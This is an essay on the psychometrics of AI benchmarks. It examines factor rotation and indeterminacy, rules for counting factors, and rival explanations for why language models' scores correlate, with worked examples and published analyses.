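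Hood takes two conditions for local homogeneity from Molenaar's work. The first is that each individual's average level stays constant over time. Training runs also fail this condition, because they trend upward. The second is that all individuals change according to the same laws. Research cited by *Logic Before Language* (2026) offers some support for this, finding that language models acquire skills along broadly similar paths across random seeds, model families and mixtures of training data. An analyst could remove the upward trend from each run and check whether the remaining fluctuations have the same structure as the differences between models.

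Even checkpoints of the same model may differ in several ways at once. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tests nine checkpoints of a single model from five stages of training. The third stage introduces both training on longer texts and data resembling records of agents at work, so either could explain a jump in scores at that point.

No published study appears to compare the factor structure across checkpoints of one run with the structure across models. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, come close. They used 102 language models to estimate how difficult each benchmark question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. They used these estimates to choose questions for 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other training runs, and to score those checkpoints. With 460 questions per benchmark, the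 rank correlation between a checkpoint's place in training and its estimated ability was 0.97, compared with 0.88 for a rival method. This suggests that estimates from a population of models are useful within a single run, but it is weak evidence of a shared structure, because almost any weighting of the questions will give a rising score if the model is improving at most of them. Hofmann and colleagues also tried using a single ability for all six benchmarks, but this gave worse results, so they used a separate ability for each.

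Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, used 6,612 checkpoints and found that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

θ ≈ a · log(compute) + b

The values of a and b can differ between language models, but each question is assumed to have the same difficulty for all of them. That assumption is part of what a test of local homogeneity would have to check. A direct test would estimate the difficulties separately for each training run and see whether they agree.

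*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) offers another partial comparison. It applies principal component analysis to the training runs of Pythia models of different sizes. The runs overlap on the top components and separate on the lower ones. This lends some support to local homogeneity, but the paper measures distances between the models' probability distributions, not benchmark scores.

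A language model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same question, because the software usually chooses each word partly at random. Truong and colleagues also collected up to 2,500 answers per question from 12 models. We can use such data to answer the question about John's 70% chance. If ten models have the same θ, we can check whether each solves a given problem about 70% of the time, or whether seven always solve it and three never do.

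Repeated sampling can't reveal a general factor inside a model. If every question starts a new conversation, success on one question doesn't affect success on the next, so across repeated runs the two are uncorrelated, apart from chance, however capable the model is. The ability would be locally irrelevant in Borsboom's sense. Failing to find a factor this way is therefore no evidence against a general ability.

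Sampling each model repeatedly shows how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between models. In *Business Arena* (2026), which tests AI agents in a simulated marketplace, that share is 64.8%. The other 35.2% is variation among runs of the same model, which differences in weights can't explain. The reliability of a single run is 0.626 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the paper's formula implies that averaging five runs would raise it to about 0.89.

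*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) also describes studies that give one model different prompts and treat its responses as a population. If researchers use each prompt for a whole set of tests, scores on different tests can correlate across prompts, but a general factor might then reflect only how carefully each prompt tells the model to work.

**Reasoning effort.** Some models have a setting that controls how much reasoning they write before they answer. This is the closest equivalent to Einstein's platform shoes, because a tester can change it without changing the weights. If the dimension on which models differ also applies within a model, more effort should raise each score in proportion to its factor loading. With the earlier loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, an increase of half a standard deviation in θ should raise the three scores by 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 standard deviations. If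 the first score rises by 0.9 and the others stay the same, effort is changing something other than θ.

A match would support local homogeneity but would not show that the cause is the same. Hood points out that two sets of data can have the same factor structure for different reasons. A small model that works for a long time might match the performance of a large one by different means. Extra effort might increase an ability or only help the model use the ability it has, depending on whether θ belongs to the weights alone or to the weights together with their settings. Researchers who think θ belongs to the weights alone would have to change the weights to find out what it causes, by training the model further or disabling part of the network.

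## What factor analysis leaves undetermined

Benchmark scores don't fully determine θ. The dispute so far has been about what θ describes, on the assumption that it is one definite number for each AI model. But two analysts can accept the same correlations and still disagree about which abilities to name, how much of each a model has, and even whether models differ in ability by degrees or come in several kinds.

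### Which abilities to name

With several latent variables, the factor model takes the form

Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

For standardised scores, Σ is the correlation table R from earlier. The loadings table Λ has a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor. Now take any matrix T for which TTᵀ = I, the identity matrix. Geometrically, T turns the axes without stretching them. Replacing Λ with ΛT gives

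(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

so the predicted correlations stay exactly as they were. Since T can turn the axes through any angle, infinitely many sets of loadings fit equally well, and testing more AI models will never separate them. A one-factor model escapes the problem, because the only freedom left is to flip the factor's sign.

The table describes four invented benchmarks in three ways, each giving the benchmarks' loadings on two factors. The benchmarks cover maths, science, coding and agent tasks (jobs a model works through in many steps).

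| Description | Maths and science | Coding and agent tasks | Correlation between the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability plus a contrast | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.8, −0.4 | 0 |
| Unrelated reasoning and coding abilities | 0.85, 0.28 | 0.28, 0.85 | 0 |
| Related reasoning and coding abilities | 0.89, 0 | 0, 0.89 | 0.6 |

Under the first description, maths and science correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.80, and so do coding and agent tasks. Maths and coding correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.48. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces the second description, and letting the factors correlate produces the third. Both give the same correlations as the first.

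The three descriptions assign different abilities to the same model. Suppose that, on the first description, a language model is one standard deviation above average on both general ability and the contrast. On the second, it is 1.41 standard deviations above average at reasoning and exactly average at coding. On the third, it is 0.45 standard deviations above average at coding. All three predict the same scores, 1.2 in maths and 0.4 in coding.

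Psychologists disagreed about this in the 1930s. Louis Thurstone gave dozens of tests to 240 students, rotated the factors, and in 1938 reported a set of "primary mental abilities", such as number, space and verbal comprehension, but no general factor like Spearman's. Spearman reanalysed the data the following year and found his general factor, though the arithmetic in both analyses could have been correct.

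Thurstone defended his choice of axes with a principle he called simple structure, under which the analyst rotates the axes until each test loads on as few factors as possible. He thought that such a position would rarely exist by accident, so finding one suggests that the axes match real causes. He also argued that these loadings stay roughly the same when the set of tests changes, whereas a general factor shifts. To demonstrate his method, he analysed measurements calculated from the length, width and height of boxes, and recovered those three dimensions.

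The demonstration worked because some measurements depended on only one dimension. If every cause affects every test, the true axes don't have simple structure. This may well be true of language models, since the computing power used in training plausibly affects all their scores.

The most popular rule for finding simple structure can also hide a general factor. Varimax, which *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* uses, maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each factor, summed over the factors. In the example, the solution with general ability and a contrast has a varimax value of zero, the lowest possible, because the squared loadings on each factor are all equal. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives the highest value. An analyst who uses varimax will therefore report reasoning and coding factors even if the scores came from a general ability and a contrast.

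Thurstone later accepted correlated factors, which made a general factor possible again. If reasoning and coding correlate at 0.6, as in the third description, a higher-order general factor with a loading of 0.77 on each would explain the correlation.

Some AI researchers fix the axes by choosing benchmarks to define them. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) assigns each skill an "anchor" benchmark, chosen for diversity and ease of interpretation, and estimates how the skills correlate. If maths could load only on one skill and coding only on another, the four invented benchmarks would give the third description. The analyst would have settled the choice of description by deciding in advance that maths and coding are pure measures of different things.

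Realism could still be true, since the scores might have real causes that match one set of axes. But a realist needs some other reason for preferring those axes, such as being able to change one factor without changing the other.

### How much of each ability a model has

Even if we know the loadings exactly and a one-factor model fits perfectly, the scores don't determine θ, because there are more unknowns than scores. With three benchmarks, each language model has three scores but four unknowns (θ and the three errors).

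Many different variables, each with a definite value for every model, could equally well be θ. This differs from the ordinary uncertainty in the earlier example, where θ had a true value that we didn't know and estimated with a standard error of 0.35.

We can construct them. Let θ̂ be the best estimate of θ from the scores, and let ρ² be the share of the factor's variance that this estimate accounts for. Take any variable s with mean 0 and variance 1 that doesn't correlate with the scores, such as rescaled dice rolls, and define

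X = θ̂ + √(1 − ρ²) · s

X has variance 1, and its correlation with each benchmark equals that benchmark's loading. Once we control for X, the benchmarks no longer correlate with one another. These are the only conditions the factor model places on θ, so X satisfies the model.

Using −s instead of s gives a rival version. The two versions have θ̂ in common and are opposed in everything else, so they correlate at ρ² − (1 − ρ²), or 2ρ² − 1. Louis Guttman showed in 1955 that two admissible versions of a factor can't correlate any less than this. If p benchmarks all have the same loading λ, then

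ρ² = pλ² / (1 + (p − 1)λ²)

| Benchmarks | Loadings | ρ² | Minimum correlation between two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.9 each | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.5 each | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.5 each | 0.50 | 0 |

The problem is therefore small for a dominant general factor. The one in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* accounts for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks, so any two variables that satisfy the model must have a correlation of at least 0.93. The problem can be severe for narrow factors. If three benchmarks each load 0.5 on "social judgment", two variables could both satisfy the model and be uncorrelated. One of the factors in *From Benchmarks to Skills* is social and ethical judgment, and its highest loading is 0.38. An exact figure would depend on the whole table of loadings, because the other tasks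 also help determine the factor, but evaluators should expect trouble with weakly loaded factors like this one.

Edwin Wilson, a mathematician at Harvard, raised the problem against Spearman in the 1920s. Steiger's *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's Some Interesting Parallels* reports that researchers discussed it widely into the early 1930s and then had the same debate again in the 1970s. The Personality Project, which documents a software package for psychological statistics, notes that people have known about the problem for almost 100 years but rarely report it.

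The obvious remedy is to add benchmarks. With loadings of 0.5, 57 benchmarks would raise the minimum correlation to 0.9. Running that many is feasible for a language model, though it would exhaust a human test-taker. More reliable data also help, and *Factor indeterminacy in generalizability theory* (1986) shows that the minimum correlation is a lower-bound estimate of reliability.

Michael Maraun argued in 1996 that infinitely many variables meet the equations' conditions for being a common factor, and that nothing in the mathematics singles out one of them as the hidden property that the tests detect. He thought that researchers who speak of detecting such a property were mistaking a metaphor for part of the model.

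Roderick McDonald replied that a factor is what a set of test questions has in common, and that we can treat those questions as a sample from an unlimited domain of similar ones. Scores on the whole domain would determine θ. Having only a few questions leaves us unsure of θ, as any small sample would.

McDonald's reply works if we can say which domain we mean. But three benchmarks with loadings of 0.5 could belong to more than one domain. We could add endless benchmarks that depend on X, or endless ones that depend on its rival, and either set would fit a one-factor model together with the original three. The two resulting factors would be uncorrelated. We need a theory of the ability to decide which new benchmarks are "similar", and factor analysis doesn't provide one.

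A realist can reject most of the rival versions of θ as causes of benchmark scores, because dice rolls don't affect how a model scores. Indeterminacy then limits what we can learn from scores, but it gives the realist no reason to doubt that a cause exists. It is more awkward for anyone who defines an ability as whatever satisfies the factor model, because many different variables satisfy it. Instrumentalists have a practical worry, since two versions of a narrow factor can fit every existing benchmark equally well but lead to different predictions about the next one.

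### How many abilities there are

Published analyses of AI benchmarks disagree about the number of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. The neuropsychological study found one, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported one large component and one small one in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

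| Analysis | Data | Rule for the number of factors | Rotation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Hull method, which trades fit against simplicity | Oblimin, which lets factors correlate | Three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | Not needed for one factor | One |
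| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 models, 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and 85% of the variance | Varimax | Eight |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, models with at least 8 scores | Parallel analysis | None, as it used principal components | One large, one borderline |

Kaiser's rule for choosing how many factors to keep retains every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that the factor accounts for more variance than a single benchmark does. But in small tables, some eigenvalues exceed 1 by chance. If a table of 60 models and 44 tasks contained only random numbers, about 18 of its 44 eigenvalues would exceed 1. Real scores contain less noise, so the rule may err less, but it still doesn't separate noise from structure. In parallel analysis, the analyst generates random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than the random ones.

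Either rule can also miss a real factor when a larger one accounts for most of the variance. The four invented benchmarks have two factors, but their eigenvalues are 2.76, 0.84, 0.20 and 0.20, so Kaiser's rule would keep only one factor, as would parallel analysis of the ordinary correlation table. At best, a one-factor model would then predict a correlation of about 0.59 for every pair, when the actual values are 0.80 and 0.48. Similarly, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) found that parallel analysis suggested one factor but a one-factor model fitted poorly. The single factor in the neuropsychological study is therefore good evidence that one dimension dominates, but weaker evidence that there are no others.

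Factor analysis can find only the differences between models that its tests measure. Burnell and colleagues used tasks from HELM, an early collection of language model tests, and several of these tasks measured how well a model predicts ordinary text. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated at −0.50 with the language modelling factor and at 0.44 with the reasoning factor. An analysis of tests that didn't include text prediction would not find the language modelling factor.

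The neuropsychological study also tested ten or fewer models on a version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual patterns. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the average of general benchmarks, but at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, which six models had. These samples are tiny, but a second factor might well have appeared if the original ten benchmarks had included several picture puzzles.

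**The choice of models.** The three-factor model of Burnell and colleagues fits poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 when 0.9 is a common minimum. They attribute this to the small sample. They also ran a Bayesian factor analysis, which is less sensitive to sample size, and again found three factors with similar loadings. But it used the same 29 AI models, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that a few unusual ones created the factors.

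The factor scores suggest that a few outlying models at least partly produced the factors. Two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model score 3.58 and 3.11 standard deviations above average on reasoning, while the next-highest model scores 1.04. Measured by squared scores, these two models account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning factor. The smallest InstructGPT model scores −4.00 on language modelling and accounts for 56% of the variance in that factor.

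The name "reasoning" is also open to question. The tasks that load most strongly on the factor are TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. Two tests of deductive reasoning load at only 0.40 and 0.28. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the factor may represent complex inductive reasoning, but they acknowledge that interpreting factors is partly subjective. The two models that score highest on it are the largest instruction-tuned OpenAI models in the sample, so "following instructions well" might be as good a name.

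*From Benchmarks to Skills* has a similar outlier. On its factor for truthfulness and instruction following, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 5.2 standard deviations above average, which would account for about 45% of the variance among 60 models. But all eight factors reappeared, with only small changes in angle, when the researchers repeatedly left out a random 30% of the models.

That result is better evidence for the space the eight factors span than for the eight named skills. The researchers rotated each new solution to match the original as closely as possible before comparing them, so the test can't show that the data favour these eight axes over another eight in the same space. The number eight is also less well supported than the space. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared, while with nine or ten, the original eight mostly remained. *From Benchmarks to Skills*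 presents the number as a compromise between statistical support and ease of interpretation, and explicitly doesn't claim that its set of skills is the only correct one.

**General capability and Claudiness.** In Epoch AI's analysis, the first principal component accounts for about half of the variance and gives positive weights to a wide range of benchmarks. The second gives positive weights to agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to two visual benchmarks and the hardest tier of a maths benchmark. The second component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest are all from OpenAI.

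Principal components are at right angles to one another, so if the first has only positive weights, every later one must have both positive and negative weights. The mixture here is therefore not a discovery about Claude. An analyst could rotate these two components into "agent skills" and "maths and vision" without losing any of the variance they capture. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores from the five most similar cases, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they were.

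Epoch AI asks whether the general component is "deep" or "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a contingent world, developers work separately on many abilities because customers want all of them. Epoch AI admits that the benchmark scores would look much the same either way. It takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths.

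Researchers later extended Epoch AI's single capability index to four skills: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the analysis on the same data produced different sets of skills. The runs agreed on one set only after the researchers assumed that human experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that new releases in a model family usually improve on older ones. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the four skills depend on them as well as on the scores.

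### Abilities or kinds of model

All these analyses assume that ability varies continuously across models, but models might instead fall into distinct kinds. Suppose that half of all language models are strong and half are weak, and let c be +1 for the strong ones and −1 for the weak ones. Like θ, c has mean 0 and variance 1. If a model's score on benchmark j is λ_j c + e_j, then benchmarks i and j correlate at λ_i λ_j, exactly as in the one-factor model. The correlations are therefore the same whether ability is continuous or takes only two values.

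The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld developed models like this around 1950. Psychometricians call them latent class models, or latent profile models when the scores are continuous. In general, K kinds of language model can produce correlations that K − 1 factors fit perfectly. For example, the correlations between the four invented benchmarks could come from three equally common kinds.

| Kind | Average in maths and science | Average in coding and agent tasks |
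|---|---|---|
| Strong at everything | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Better at maths and science | −0.08 | −1.06 |
| Better at coding and agent tasks | −1.06 | −0.08 |

These averages again give correlations of 0.80 and 0.48, although no model in this population has more or less "reasoning ability" than others of its kind. Ordinary factor analysis can't detect the difference because, as Borsboom and colleagues note, it uses only the means, variances and covariances of the scores.

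Other features of the data can help distinguish separate kinds of model from a smooth scale. If there are distinct kinds, the scores may form clusters with gaps between them. An analyst could also look only at the strongest models. If they form a single kind, their scores on different benchmarks should no longer correlate, whereas on a smooth scale the correlations should shrink but not disappear. This requires many models that are reasonably independent of one another, which versions of the same model are not.

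Some of the published factors look more like kinds than scales. In the analysis by Burnell and colleagues, 26 of the 29 models have reasoning scores between −0.60 and 0.61, and two closely related models score above 3. It is at least as natural to say that the sample contained two unusual models as to say that reasoning ability varied along a scale.

Claudiness could likewise be a scale on which any model might score high or low, or just a sign of which company trained the model. Testing models from another developer that concentrated on agentic coding would help decide between these readings. If they also scored high, the component would reflect a way of training, and "Claudiness" would be the wrong name for it.

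## Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, however analysts count or rotate their factors. When every test in a battery correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. A realist can explain it by a single ability that helps with everything, but at least three other explanations predict the same correlations.

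### How strong the pattern is

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac analyzed scores on twelve tests from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Discarding near-copies reduced their sample from 3,862 models to 591. All 66 correlations between tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. Their mean was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in human test batteries. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

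Some of this difference comes from the tests. Chance affects scores less on long tests, and the mean correlation among the six shortest tests was only 0.63. The battery was also narrow. Nine of the twelve tests used questions from one benchmark, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability.

Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks from many different makers. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories, so a benchmark's subject makes little difference. But some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will correlate almost automatically, because a model from 2019 does badly on all of them.

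Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training. Gignac had already leaned towards achievement in *Defining Intelligence*, a 2024 paper with Szodorai. On this view, a test of intelligence needs new problems. When IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that IBM had designed it to answer *Jeopardy!* questions. He wanted it to take a set of unfamiliar IQ tests before its programmers could adapt it to them.

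Kovacs and Conway (2016) point out in *Process Overlap Theory* that any table of entirely positive correlations yields a general factor as a matter of algebra. The general factor is therefore not additional evidence, and an explanation has to account for the correlations themselves.

### Many small elements

In 1916, Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that correlations like those Spearman found could arise without a general factor. In his later "sampling" model, the mind contains a large number N of small, independent elements he called bonds, which might be pieces of information, practised skills or habits of thought.

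To apply the model to AI, suppose each element varies across models with variance 1, and that being strong in one element makes a model no more likely to be strong in another. Test i draws on each element with probability p_i, and the score is the sum of the elements it draws on. The test then uses about p_i N elements, so its variance is p_i N. If the tests draw independently, a given element is in both test i and test j with probability p_i p_j. The two tests therefore share about p_i p_j N elements, and only these contribute to their covariance. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

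r = p_i p_j N / √(p_i N × p_j N) = √(p_i p_j)

If there are 1,000 elements and two tests use 60% and 50% of them, the tests share about 300, and their correlation is 300 / √(600 × 500) = 0.55.

Since √(p_i p_j) is √p_i times √p_j, a one-factor model with loadings of √p_i and √p_j predicts the same correlation. The three invented benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 could be tests that use 81%, 64% and 49% of the elements. Adding a fourth test wouldn't distinguish the two models. With four tests, a single factor requires that r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃, which Spearman used to check for a general factor. In Thomson's model both sides equal √(p₁p₂p₃p₄), so its data satisfy this equation too. *Measuring mental capacity*, which shows how to fit Thomson's model to data, describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable although they give radically different accounts of the brain.

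Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson assumed what he was trying to explain away. An element that can help on any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson replaced one general factor with "a gaggle of little gs".

The total of all a model's elements correlates with test i at √p_i, which is the test's loading. Once we hold the total fixed, the tests no longer correlate. The total therefore meets every condition that the factor model places on θ, even though it is only a sum. If a developer improves only elements that a certain test doesn't use, the total rises and the score on that test stays the same. Thomson wrote in 1950 that his dispute with the factor analysts would disappear if they admitted that factors might be no more real than an average or a cost-of-living index, although he dropped the passage from the next edition of his book.

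### Skills that help one another

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, imagine ecologists who survey several lakes and find that the lakes with better water also have more fish and more kinds of plants. The ecologists could suppose that a hidden "lake factor" causes all of this, but they could also explain it by the ways in which the parts of a lake support one another. Van der Maas and colleagues think mental abilities may work similarly. A better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for example, and these make the child's memory more efficient. They call this mutualism and describe it by the equation

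dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j. Here x_i is the level of ability i, a_i sets how fast it grows, K_i is the level at which it would stop growing without help, and M_ij is how much ability j helps it. Growth stops when the right-hand side reaches zero, which happens when

x_i = K_i + Σ M_ij x_j

If two abilities each help the other with weight m, solving the two equations gives x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂) / (1 − m²), and the same for x₂ with K₁ and K₂ swapped, so each ability depends partly on the other's limit. If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 2m / (1 + m²). A weight of 0.3 gives a correlation of 0.55, the same as in the example of Thomson's model, though here the two abilities have nothing in common at the start.

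### Processes that tests share

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's explanation, but in their theory the overlap between tests isn't random. They distinguish general processes, such as those that control attention, from processes specific to one domain, such as verbal or spatial tasks, and hold that tests use the general ones more often. Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain that the general processes make all tests correlate, while the specific ones make similar tests cluster. The theory would reproduce Epoch AI's two medians if general processes accounted for 68% of the variance in every benchmark and processes specific to the benchmark's category accounted for another 11%.

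Kovacs and Conway's main evidence against a single ability comes from brain damage. Some injuries impair spatial abilities and leave verbal ones intact, while others do the reverse. If a person used one general ability for both vocabulary and mental rotation, they argue, an injury couldn't impair performance on only one of them. A defender of general intelligence can reply that the injury damaged a more specific ability that the impaired task also requires. Kovacs and Conway acknowledge this reply but think that, since injuries can impair so many abilities separately, a general ability would explain little.

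None of these explanations is fully instrumentalist. Kovacs and Conway agree with Borsboom and colleagues that taking a latent variable seriously means identifying something real, and they think the real things are the processes.

### The same explanations in a language model

Scale is the obvious candidate for a single cause, since a larger model trained on more text can improve at everything. But in Ilić and Gignac's data the number of parameters correlates at only 0.54 with the general factor, so it accounts for about 29% of the variance. Scale would support realism about general capability only if it worked by increasing a single thing inside the model. More computing power might instead improve a model's arithmetic and its knowledge of history separately, just as a bigger budget might improve a school's results in both chemistry and music without giving the pupils any general ability.

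The facts and routines that models learn from their training text would be the equivalent of Thomson's elements. Developers use overlapping collections of web text, so benchmarks by different makers may well draw on the same facts and routines. However, these elements are unlikely to be independent, because a larger model probably has more of nearly all of them.

Narrow tests are also a problem for Thomson's model. Van der Maas and colleagues report an objection by the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck that some very narrow tests load heavily on the general factor, although they should need few elements. Similarly, in Ilić and Gignac's study of language models, the highest loading, 0.96, belongs to a set of 53 questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics. By Thomson's formula, those questions would draw on an implausible 92% of the elements, more than a 1,217-question test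 of miscellaneous knowledge would.

Mutualism would have to happen during training. A model that reads better may learn more from a maths textbook, and practice at proofs may help it to follow a legal argument. Process overlap would involve subskills that most benchmarks require, such as understanding the question, keeping track of intermediate results and giving the answer in the right format. A model that is bad at formatting its answers will score poorly on all of those benchmarks, however strong its other abilities are. All of these explanations could be partly true.

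### Has the general factor weakened?

If developers now specialise more, benchmark scores should rise together less closely. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this has begun to happen. He grouped models by release date and ran a separate principal component analysis for each period on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and coding.

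| Period | Models | Mean correlation | Variance captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension now separates these models from those that rely on knowledge learned in training.

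Four models are far too few to show this. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the third period, which destroys any real correlation, and in one shuffle in twenty the first component still explained at least 64% of the variance. With only four models, chance will produce such a figure more often. He accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor. He puts more weight on the earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, but that is also uncertain. A single correlation of 0.73 among seven models has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96.

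The correlations could also fall because the benchmarks became too easy. Suppose differences in one ability give models' scores on each of two benchmarks a standard deviation of 9 points, and unrelated errors on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 3. Ability then accounts for 81/90 of the variance in each benchmark's scores, so the benchmarks correlate at 0.90. If the best models all approach full marks and the spread due to ability shrinks to 3 points while the errors stay the same, the correlation drops to 9/18, or 0.50, although one ability still produces it.

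Krakauer also reports that models seem to trade some skills for others. After he added a fifth benchmark and removed the first component from the scores of 19 models, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. The component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so removing it is roughly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's five remaining scores then sum to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. An average of −0.24 is therefore no evidence that improving one skill harms another. Such harm would have counted against mutualism.

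The study gives better evidence that the positive manifold isn't just a result of newer models being better at everything. The seven models in the third period came out within six months of one another, and their first component was still larger than in 99.9% of the shuffles. With the time trend removed, the first component for the 19 models still explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%.

### Telling the explanations apart

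*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests a test that uses the geometry of the scores instead of their correlations. Each AI model is a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. If a single ability plus random noise produces the scores, then without the noise all the points would lie on a straight line. In Thomson's model, with more elements than tests, the points could lie anywhere.

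Ilić and Gignac's results already count against the strict single-ability account. Their tests have a median reliability of 0.97, so noise should account for only about 3% of the variance in a typical test, yet the general factor leaves about a third unexplained. A realist can attribute the rest to narrower abilities, but then the points no longer have to lie on a line, and the test can't distinguish between the two models.

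Watching correlations develop would be more informative. In the mutualism model, abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated as they grow. Researchers could train a few dozen small models on different mixtures of text and calculate the correlations between benchmarks at each stage of training. On the other accounts, there is no particular reason for the correlations to keep growing once scores are well above chance. Until then, noise would hide them on any account. If the models were all the same size and trained on the same amount of text, the experiment would also show how much of the positive manifold comes from scale, because differences in scale couldn't explain any correlations that remained.

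Researchers could also train a model on maths alone and see what else improves.

| Explanation | What should improve besides maths |
|---|---|
| Single ability | Every benchmark, in proportion to its loading, if the training raises the ability itself |
| Sampling | Each benchmark, according to how many of the improved elements it uses |
| Process overlap | Benchmarks that need the processes which the training improved |
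| Mutualism | Little at first, but the model should then learn related subjects faster |

If the maths training improved nothing else, a realist could still say that it had raised only a skill specific to maths. Mutualism's prediction is easier to test, because researchers can copy the model before the maths training, teach law to both the copy and the maths-trained model, and see which learns it faster.

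## Does successful prediction show that a capability is real?

Training experiments like these are slow and expensive, but many people have used benchmark scores to predict other scores. Realists can argue that the success of these predictions is evidence that capabilities are real.

1. A few numbers calculated from an AI model's benchmark scores predict how well it does on tasks that played no part in the calculation.
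2. This would be surprising if the numbers tracked nothing real about the model.
3. So they probably track something real.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a famous argument of this form in the 1970s, when he said that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. The version about AI is a good argument against pure luck, but it shows only that the numbers track something real. That would be true even if they tracked only how much computing power a developer had used in training, and nobody means that by "reasoning ability". A realist about reasoning still has to show that the numbers track reasoning ability itself.

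### What a prediction needs

Instrumentalists reply that prediction requires only a stable correlation. Many American car insurers use credit histories to predict claims, although unpaid bills don't cause collisions. A realist will want to know why the correlation is stable. Perhaps carefulness, income, or a combination of factors affects both credit histories and claims, but the insurer can set prices without finding out.

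For predictions that simply weight scores and add them up, we can make this reply exact. Take the three invented benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, whose correlations are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The best prediction of the third score from the other two is

x₃ ≈ 0.47x₁ + 0.22x₂

and it accounts for 42% of the variance in x₃. Both the weights and the 42% depend only on the three correlations. Since Thomson's many independent elements can produce the same correlations as a single ability, they lead to the same prediction, with the same success. Predictions of this kind can't favour one account over the other.

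The step from successful prediction to a real capability is an inference to the best explanation, and van Fraassen objected that the best explanation anyone has thought of may only be the best of a bad lot. This is a particular problem in psychometrics, where researchers often compare a common factor with chance, which is easy to rule out, and much less often with sampling or mutualism. The psychologist Brian Haig defends factor analysis as reasoning from effects to possible causes, but he treats it as a way to generate hypotheses that researchers must then compare with their rivals.

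Van Fraassen also argued that science succeeds because scientists drop theories that predict badly, so the surviving theories predict well whether or not they are true. Similarly, if a team analyzing benchmarks tries anything from one to ten components and publishes the results for the number that predicted best, the accuracy of its predictions is less surprising than it looks.

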